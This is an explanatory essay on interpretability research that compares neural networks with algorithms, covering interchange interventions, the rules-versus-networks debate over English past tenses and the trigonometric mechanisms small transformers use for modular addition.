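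h₁ and h₂ still contain the two inputs. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of graph paper, the network has turned the paper by 20 degrees. Turning it back gives new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If we replace the first of these coordinates and then turn the paper again, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28. The total is now 1.88, and the answer is correctly yes.

For larger networks, a computer can find a suitable rotation by making many small adjustments to it, each of which improves the match between network and algorithm. The network stays fixed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this method distributed alignment search. They used it to find the three-gate algorithm in the first layer of the trained networks, with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%.

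They also tried other algorithms that would solve the puzzle. One, in which the network stores the first object and does all the comparing later, scored about 50% in every layer. They also could not split the part that held the first comparison to recover which object had come first. That part of the network's activity had kept whether the two objects were the same but discarded the objects themselves.

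The same method gave a different result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A neat algorithm would record whether the first word implies the second, record whether the sentence contains a "not", and reverse the verdict if it does. After rotation, this algorithm matched BERT perfectly. But the part that seemed to record whether "taxi" implies "car" split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was storing the two words side by side rather than the relation between them. An algorithm can therefore match a network perfectly even when the network works differently, and it takes further swaps to find the difference.

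In the pairs puzzle, there is good evidence that a neat description fits the network. The training rewarded only right answers, and nobody told the network to compare one pair at a time. A memorised list of answers would not have worked on the new test objects, so the task pushed the network towards some general method of comparing, though not necessarily the three gates.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that solves the puzzle. One gate compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. Another gate computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. No part of the circuit compares the second pair. Even so, we can define "the second comparison" as whatever the two gates jointly imply, which is "same" when they agree and "different" when they don't. Under this translation, the circuit perfectly matches the three-gate algorithm. But "setting the first comparison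 to 1" now means fixing the first gate at 1 and rebuilding the other gate so that it responds only to the second pair.

Few people would say that this circuit compares the pairs separately. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network can agree exactly with an algorithm when we make matching changes to both, even if the network has no particular place for each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter definition requires a separate block of the network for each variable, but this is much easier to satisfy if we may redescribe the network before dividing it into blocks.

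### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much easier. If an alignment map can be any reversible translation of each layer's activations, then every network matches every algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
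3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activation that leads to it.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these is far-fetched for a modern language model, though the second and third can fail. Together they suggest roughly why the theorem holds. A powerful enough map can recover the network's input from a layer's activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to pass on the answer. Putnam's rock also matched because of the translation, but it matched only a record of one run, whereas these matches also hold under interchange interventions.

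Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps, which are proven to exist, can also be found in practice. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest uses the units as they are. Linear maps, such as rotations, mix the units by weighted sums. For non-linear maps, the researchers used a second neural network whose steps can all be reversed.

On the pairs puzzle, linear maps gave the same pattern as before, this time on swaps that weren't used to fit the map. The two comparisons were easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third. These results suggest that the network makes its comparisons early and has merged them by the end, but non-linear maps matched nearly perfectly in every layer and so didn't show where the comparisons take place. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

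The language models' task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest ever learn the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

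These untrained models could not complete the sentences, so they weren't using the algorithm or any other method of completing them. The ability must have come from fitting the map. Linear maps did much worse on these models. As the largest model learned the task, the linear maps' score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but when the researchers fitted a map using one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the interchange accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names, whereas the algorithm applies to any two people.

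*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers test any explanation of a network by applying the same method to many randomised versions of it. They should accept the explanation only if it fits the real network better than the randomised ones. A non-linear map that scores 100% on random models fails this test however well it fits the trained one. The paper's title refers to a demonstration in which a carelessly analysed brain scan appeared to show activity in a dead fish.

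### Which matches count?

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear maps. A reason for this restriction is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the values it receives, so the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can pick out. Many studies of language models have found such linear encodings, for example of sentiment and of whether a statement is true. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a language model trained on ordinary text stores one of an algorithm's variables in a non-linear way.

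Smaller networks sometimes encode information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found that some of them stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, and no rotation could separate them. Anyone who looked only for linear encodings would have missed how these networks stored the order. Sutter and colleagues also think there is strong evidence that other networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

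They also point out that researchers can't find out how networks encode information by using a method that assumes the answer. They lean towards linear encoding because the linear maps improved as the Pythia model did, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also don't completely rule out false matches. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied rotations to random networks, small networks scored no better than chance. The score rose once the middle layer was at least hundreds of times larger, because there was so much random structure to search through. Limiting the maps to linear ones is therefore a sensible default, but the results still need checking against random networks.

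Another proposal is to require that a network's states represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has summarised the three usual conditions for representation: a state must carry information about what it represents, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent.

The first-pair units in the hand-built network meet all three conditions. Their values show whether the two shapes are the same, and the swaps show that the output depends on those values. If a fault set both units to 0 when the shapes were different, the network would wrongly treat them as the same. The idle copy of d₁ in the second row carries the same information but fails the condition of use, because the network's answers don't depend on it.

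The conditions are less helpful for choosing between maps than they look, though. The evidence that the network uses a state comes from swaps, and what counts as a swap depends on the map. If any map is allowed, it is easy to define strange states that carry information and affect the output. A separate test would have to draw on something else, such as what the network was trained to respond to.

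Error raises a similar problem. Suppose a trained network follows the three-gate algorithm except on one pair of different shapes, which it treats as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But a slightly longer algorithm that includes the exception describes the network exactly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with an algorithm in place of a cause. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible reasons to prefer it. For example, a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally make better predictions.

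They also take the meanings of the inputs and outputs as given. The network's causal organisation explains why the first-pair units indicate sameness, but not why they indicate sameness of shape.

The philosophers themselves are more permissive. They are inclined to accept all the matches as implementations, including those the theorem guarantees, but to deny that every implementation explains something. They accept them all because any match gives a person who knows the map complete control over the network in the algorithm's own terms. They think we could hardly ask for more if we only wanted to understand one fixed machine on one fixed list of inputs.

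We usually want an explanation to help us predict what will happen next. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve the puzzle with arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. The same test works for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate the variables that a model relied on in certain tasks, and could then predict how well it would do on altered versions. In one task of this kind, the model judges whether a price lies between two amounts, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. By this standard, the non-linear maps that failed on new names were poor explanations, however well they scored on familiar ones.

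No finite set of tests can guarantee that a network will match an algorithm on the next input. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* notes that for any network that fits an algorithm on the inputs tested so far, there could be another that behaves identically on those inputs but departs from the algorithm on a new one. This limit applies to every scientific generalisation, and it is a reason to test explanations on inputs as different as possible from the ones used to find them.

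Requiring predictions seems the best guide for research, because it rejects the suspicious matches without assuming that all encoding is linear. But this requirement leaves "implements" with very little meaning. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, knowing that a network implements the three gates adds hardly anything to knowing that it gives the right answers. People who think that having a mind depends on running the right algorithm need a stronger notion. They could perhaps build one from the same test, since whether a map keeps working on new inputs depends on the network and the map, not on anyone's interests.

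### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Even without elaborate maps, the match between algorithms and networks is rarely unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. For complicated tasks, researchers may not have even one plausible algorithm to test.

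Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore ask an easier question, whether two networks work the same way, whatever that way is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task, then measure how similar the variants' internal activations are. The two networks score close to 1 on a measure called congruity if variants of the same network are no more similar than variants of different networks, and 0 if they are always more similar.

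They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, converted each program into a network, and made a hundred variants of each network. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result, while the other two count to find duplicates. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. All the networks were right at least 96% of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

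Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve it in one way and GPT-2 models in another. The congruity scores mostly matched those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But two of the Pythia models also showed some congruity with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

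Their measure of similarity is itself linear, since it is based on how well weighted sums of one network's activations can reproduce the other's. Two networks that ran the same algorithm could therefore seem to work differently if one encoded the algorithm's variables linearly and the other did not.

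## The English past tense: rules or a network

In the 1980s nobody had yet worked out how to find an algorithm inside a network by swapping parts of its activity, so psychologists who wanted to know whether people think by following rules had to compare the behavior of people and networks. Much of their argument was about the past tense of English verbs.

### Why verbs became the test

Most English verbs are regular and form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "walked". About 180 are irregular, with past tenses such as "went", "sang" and "hit". The regular pattern seems to come from a rule that applies to any verb, whatever it means or sounds like, while speakers seem to learn the irregular forms one at a time. A theory of how people produce past tenses therefore has to explain both the regular pattern and the many exceptions.

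Many researchers concluded from children's speech that children work out a rule for forming the past tense. Very young children use only a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs, and usually get them right. Later they start to say "goed" and "wented", even for verbs they used to get right, and it takes several years for the correct forms to replace these mistakes. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children who have just learned an invented verb, "rick", will often say that someone "ricked". Adults don't say "goed" or "ricked", so children can't be copying them.

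### A network without a rule

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to show that a network could form past tenses as if by rule, with no rule written in it. They compared this behavior to a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule can describe that structure, but nothing that produces it contains the rule.

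Their network turned the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. It took in each word as an unordered set of features, so they preserved the order of the sounds by splitting words into overlapping triples. "Came", for example, became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. There are over 40,000 possible triples, and giving each its own input and output unit would have required about two billion connections. Instead they used 460 coarser units on each side. One stood for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. Each triple switched on 16 units and most of the units similar to those, so what the network learned about one verb carried over to verbs that sounded like it.

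Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, and the weights of all 211,600 connections started at zero. An output unit added up the weights of its connections from the active input units, and the higher the total, the more likely it was to switch on. If it stayed off when it should have been on, the program raised those weights by one, and if it came on when it should have been off, the program lowered them by one. The program used the same set of weights for regular verbs like "walk" and irregular verbs like "go".

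Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, most of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Adding the new verbs made the network worse at the common irregular ones, and for about twenty rounds it tended to favor forms like "gived" over "gave". It then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

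They also tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. It got more than 90% of the sound features right, where guessing would get about half. When it had to produce whole words, the correct past tense was its only strong answer for 48 of the 72 regular verbs. It produced both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling", and both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep". It turned "mail" into "membled" and had no strong answer for "jump". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children aren't perfect either, since those in Berko's study gave invented verbs a regular ending only 51% of the time.

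### Faults of one model and faults of a whole class

Pinker and Prince (1988) replied with more than a hundred pages of criticism in *On Language and Connectionism*. They counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as failures. That count is a little harsh, because for 12 of those verbs the network's strong answers included the right one. For example, it gave both "guard" and "guarded". But the network was supposed to have reached the adult stage by then, and adults don't hesitate over "guarded".

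Many of the faults came from the triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples, so the network couldn't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common even though they sound alike. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, though no human language reverses every word. A better way of coding sounds would solve these problems.

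The order of training was a more serious fault. The network began to make childlike errors because the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to about 80%. Pinker and Prince checked records of young children's speech and found that about half of the verbs the children used were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. A jump like the network's therefore could not explain the children's errors. This is their most damaging point, since the model was meant mainly to explain the three stages.

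Other criticisms apply to any network that represents a word only by its sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", and no such network can produce both. Adding features for meaning wouldn't solve the problem, because "hit", "strike" and "slap" have similar meanings but form their past tenses in three different ways. Pinker and Prince argued that a system needs a way to record that two words are different words. It also needs a variable, a slot that any stem can fill, so that it can add "-ed" to "jump" even if it has learned little about verbs that sound like "jump".

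They also argued that a direct route from stem to past tense misses what English endings have in common. The regular ending has a "t" sound in "walked", a "d" sound in "jogged" and an extra vowel in "patted". Plurals vary in the same way, as in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", and so do possessives. This suggests that speakers have one process for adjusting consonants and use it with many endings. Rumelhart and McClelland's design would need a separate network for each ending, and each would have to learn the pattern from scratch.

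Neither set of faults shows that networks can't follow rules. In a letter about their paper, Pinker and Prince denied claiming that networks of this type can't learn the past tense rule in principle. They were asking which theory is true of people. They had even described a network that does follow a rule. If each input unit connects only to the matching output unit, the network copies whatever it receives. The rule "copy the stem" describes this network exactly, although the rule isn't written anywhere inside it. Since a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, the honeycomb comparison helps Rumelhart and McClelland less than it seems to.

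### A rule plus a memory

In Pinker and Prince's account, speakers memorise irregular past tenses and have a rule that adds "-ed" to any stem. Retrieving an irregular form from memory blocks the rule. A child says "goed" after learning the rule but before firmly connecting "went" with "go".

Irregular verbs behave like memorised items. The ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and irregular verbs that become rare tend to turn regular over the centuries. People say "forgo the pleasure", but "forwent the pleasure" sounds odd because hardly anyone has heard it. With rare regular verbs, the past tense sounds fine, so "eked out" is as natural as "eke out". The "-ed" rule also seems to apply regardless of sound when a verb has no stored past tense. Ice hockey players say that someone "high-sticked" the goalie, not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from a noun. Stan Kuczaj found in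 1977 that children's mastery of irregular past tenses correlates with their age, as one would expect if it depends on how often they have heard them. Their mastery of regular past tenses correlates with the length of their sentences, a measure of how far their grammar has developed.

But irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing", "ring" and "spring", and children sometimes extend these patterns to produce "brang" or "bote". *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* concedes that a memory made up of separate slots can't explain this. Pinker later described the memory as associative, much like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, but kept the rule for regular verbs. This account still doesn't explain why many irregular past tenses, such as "felt" and "kept", end in the same sounds as regular ones.

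McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 that the regular ending doesn't behave like a rule either. A rule that applies to every stem should be learned suddenly and work the same way whatever a verb sounds like or means. They reported that children learn the ending gradually and that both sound and meaning affect its use. Gradual learning is weak evidence against rules, because Pinker and Prince had already sketched a rule learner that also learns gradually. It starts with narrow rules such as "add t after p", merges the ones that make the same change, and strengthens a rule each time it fits another verb.

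The effect of sound is harder to reconcile with a single general rule. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found in 2003 that people prefer the regular past tense of an invented verb more strongly when nearly all the real verbs that sound like it are regular. They still explained this with rules, using a program that learned many overlapping rules of varying reliability and matched people's judgments better than a program that worked by analogy. Their system has rules but isn't neat, so choosing between rules and networks isn't the same as choosing between neat and messy mechanisms.

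Twenty-five years after the model appeared, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had "won". But they noted that researchers in many areas had adopted the model's central ideas and now paid much more attention to the statistics of language.

### John loves Mary

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which appeared in the same issue of the journal *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince's paper. Fodor had proposed in 1975 that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine as words do in sentences. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged.

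Their main evidence was systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order. If people instead acquired thoughts one by one, as a tourist learns sentences from a phrasebook, someone might be able to think one but not the other.

A network that just switches on features for John, Mary and loving can't distinguish the thought that John loves Mary from the thought that Mary loves John. It could have a separate unit for each whole thought, but then nothing would guarantee that a network with one of these units also had the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a connectionist network can't explain systematicity unless it has symbols that combine. If it does have them, they argued, it only implements a language of thought, and the psychological theory is about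 the symbols rather than the network.

The first half of the dilemma is sound for networks that use only a set of features. It is less clear that a language of thought explains systematicity. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has pointed out that a system of symbols could have a grammar that allows "John" to come before "loves" but never after it. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore also have to assume that the grammar is general, just as connectionists have to assume that a network has the right connections.

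The second half moves too quickly from "implements" to "only implements". How adjusting connections could give a brain symbols that combine is itself a large question about the mind. Pinker and Prince also described a possibility between the two halves, in which a network might have meaningful parts that combine in lawful ways but are very different from the symbols anyone would have proposed by studying language alone.

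### Rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, argued in 1988 that rules and symbols describe thinking only approximately, as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics, and that the exact laws describe the activity of a network's units. Pinker and Prince objected that nobody calls a program an approximate description of a computer, because the program and the circuit diagram are both exact descriptions at different levels.

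Which comparison fits a mind depends on how its behaviour departs from the rules. If people follow a rule except when they are tired or distracted, the rule may well exactly describe a mechanism that sometimes breaks down. But if the departures follow a pattern that the rule leaves out, as with the effect of similar-sounding verbs, the lower-level description explains something that the rule doesn't. Smolensky's view is therefore plausible for the past tense if the rule is just "add -ed", but less plausible against a theory with many rules of different strengths, which can predict the same pattern.

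Smolensky also showed how a network could represent who loves whom without having a separate unit for each symbol. Suppose that John is the pair of numbers (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1), and that the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Multiply each number for a person by each number for that person's role, then add the results for the two people:

| Thought | First person × role | Second person × role | Sum |
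|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John × lover = (1, 1, 1, 1) | Mary × loved = (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| Mary loves John | Mary × lover = (1, 1, −1, −1) | John × loved = (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

The sums differ, and the network can recover the people from them. To find the lover, it averages the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 1), or John, in the top row and (1, −1), or Mary, in the bottom row. The same method works for any two people.

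Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that (2, 0, 0, 2) has no part that is the symbol for John, and that a symbol that isn't there can't cause anything. But a later layer of the network can do the averaging. If researchers changed the lover from John to Mary in the sum and the network then drew the conclusions appropriate to Mary, the hidden part would have affected the result. Smolensky's scheme answers the charge that networks can't be systematic, but it does so by giving the network parts that combine according to a general rule, which is most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn had demanded.

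### Better networks

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the past tense in 2018 with a newer type of network. It reads a stem one sound at a time and writes the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need triples. They trained it on about 4,000 verbs without adding the regular ones all at once. It learned its training verbs almost perfectly and gave the correct past tense for nearly all the regular verbs it hadn't seen. These results resolved most of the complaints about the 1986 network's poor performance.

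But it didn't follow that the network generalised as people do. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same type of network many times from different random starting points. Its preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs varied between runs. Even averaged over many runs, they fitted people's preferences less well than Albright and Hayes's rules did. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) gives the correlations with human judgments as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

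Other researchers tested compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed on "jump twice". Similar weaknesses persisted in some later networks. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on verbs it had seen only in other tenses. The transformer translated none of the irregular verbs correctly. It also struggled with "plans to" after seeing "planned to", apparently because it had stored the verb and "to" as a single unit.

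In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a standard transformer to do much better by training it instead on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own words and grammar. In each one it saw a few examples and had to work out new combinations. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. On a test of this kind, the network and 25 people both got about 80% right and made similar mistakes. The network still failed when the answers had to be longer, or the sentences more complex, than any it had practised on.

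These results show that a network can learn a regular ending, or learn to combine words systematically, without built-in rules. It may still acquire rules during training. Each of Lake and Baroni's invented languages followed a compositional grammar, so training rewarded any mechanism that could use such a grammar, possibly including something very like Fodor's symbols.

### Invented words and language models

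Researchers now give Berko's test to language models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared how models and people form the plurals of 30 invented words in each of several languages. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is. Widely spoken languages usually have more text for a model to learn from, so the models probably rely on seeing many examples.

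Networks over-generalise one Spanish verb pattern. The stem in "pongo" (I put) also appears in "ponga" and the rest of the present subjunctive, but not in "pones" (you put). Nothing about the sounds or meanings explains why these forms go together. In an earlier study, 107 Spanish speakers heard or read two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and supplied a third. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* concludes that networks apply the pattern to new verbs more readily than people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested five versions of a network that works with individual characters, and none generalised the pattern as people do.

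Such tests often can't show whether a model uses a rule or analogy, because the two give the same answers wherever a pattern is regular. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, therefore studied a pattern that varies, the use of "-ity" or "-ness" to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers made up 50 adjectives of each type, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked to which noun the language model GPT-J gave the higher probability.

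They compared GPT-J's choices with those of Albright and Hayes's rule program and an analogy program, which works by similarity to stored examples. Both programs learned from words in GPT-J's training text. One version of each counted each word once, and another counted every occurrence. For "-able" and "-ish", all the programs agreed with GPT-J equally often. For "-ous", the analogy program that counted occurrences agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, and the better rule program 66%. For "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

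The programs formed different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative", for example. The rule programs chose "pepulativity" because the most reliable rule they had learned for it was to use "-ity" after "-tive". The analogy program that counted occurrences chose "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did, because "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

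Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules here. The comparison alone is too close to establish that, and a program that disagrees with GPT-J on three words in ten is at best a rough guide to what happens inside it. Their stronger evidence is that GPT-J's preferences depended on how often individual words occurred, even for the regular types of adjective, where a rule should treat all words alike. They also note that people seem to generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, not from how often each one occurs.

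Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the next sound, but the models are trained only on text. A model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. Kim and Lee looked for a direction in these lists that separates words that begin with a vowel sound from the rest. They identified it using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

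To find out whether the models use this direction, they invented words by creating new lists of numbers, 500 for each model. They asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the invented word at the end. When they changed only the part of the list that lies along the direction, the model's preference shifted from "a" to "an". The words were new to the models, so the models couldn't have memorised which article goes with them.

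This is good evidence for one part of a rule, a single condition that the models apply to new words. Kim and Lee caution that it doesn't show a symbolic rule inside the models. Their main result is an average over the 500 words, while a strict rule would give the same answer for every word on the same side of the line. The whole process can still be complicated even if the condition is simple. A model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the next word, and Kim and Lee found that it does so by predicting that word and using the predicted word's first sound.

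## How neural networks add numbers

Addition is a cleaner test than the past tense because it has no irregular cases, and anyone can make up new sums to check whether a network has learned a general method or only memorised examples. Researchers have found a neat mechanism based on trigonometry in small networks that do nothing but add. In language models, which pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, they have found what looks more like a patchwork of methods.

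### Numbers on a clock face

The small networks learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of how a network does this. The study used a clock with 113 hours and a very small transformer with 512 neurons. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate their size or order.

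During training, the network came to represent the numbers as points on circles, so adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. For a clock hand of length 1, the cosine of its angle clockwise from 12 is the height of its tip above the centre, and the sine is how far the tip is to the right.

| Hour | Angle | Cosine (height) | Sine (distance to the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 |
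| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The network works with the cosines and sines, not with the angles themselves. It combines them according to two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 + 3, the first identity gives 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. These are the cosine and sine for 1 o'clock, the right answer.

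To choose an answer, the network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed position. The right answer, 1, gets a score of 1, but 12 and 2 both get 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers would get more than 0.99. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle is too imprecise, so the network adds up the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds.

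Suppose we add a second clock whose hand moves 150° for each hour instead of 30°. The right answer scores 1 on this clock too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 went round one of them 14 times.

### Checking the trigonometry

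The first clue was that almost everything in the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues then looked at ten weighted sums of the neurons' activity, which they expected to hold the cosine and sine of the answer on each circle. By the first identity, each cosine should be one product minus an equal amount of another. On the circle that goes round 14 times, the network computed 44.6 times the first product minus 43.6 times the second. The predicted terms accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each of the ten sums. The researchers used only weighted sums, which are simpler than the elaborate translations that can match almost any algorithm to a network.

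They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error that training is designed to lower, by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

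The trigonometric formula for the scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Most of the rest seems to be noise, since the network does better without it. More importantly, it was unclear how the neurons computed the products in the identities, since each neuron can only add up its inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative.

### The delayed switch from memorising

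The researchers had trained the network on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in accuracy in 2022 and called them grokking.

To find out what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on its five frequencies at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for the sums it had memorised, but its results on new sums barely changed. The jump came in the next few thousand passes, as the memorised answers disappeared. The training included weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's connections, and the circles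 needed smaller weights than a store of separate answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never made the jump.

Memorising was enough for the sums the network was scored on, so the task didn't force it to use a neat mechanism straight away. The network came to use circles because they did the same job more efficiently, and they happened to work on new sums too. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using.

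### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network could lead to a different procedure. They trained transformers to add on a 59-hour clock and disabled attention in some of them. Attention lets one input control how strongly another affects the result, which makes it easier for a network to multiply. Without attention, the network can still add the two numbers' positions on the clock, which is much the same as finding the point midway between them.

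For 10 + 3, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, half the angle for 1 o'clock. For 5 + 8, which also makes 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 1 are on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, like slices of pizza, and the network has to determine which pair the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values instead of products. Absolute values are easy to compute with units like those in the network that compared two pairs, because the absolute value of x is max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

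The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to cause mistakes. Using several circles mostly solves this. A pizza network got 33% of sums right when it could use only one of its circles, and 91% with three. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

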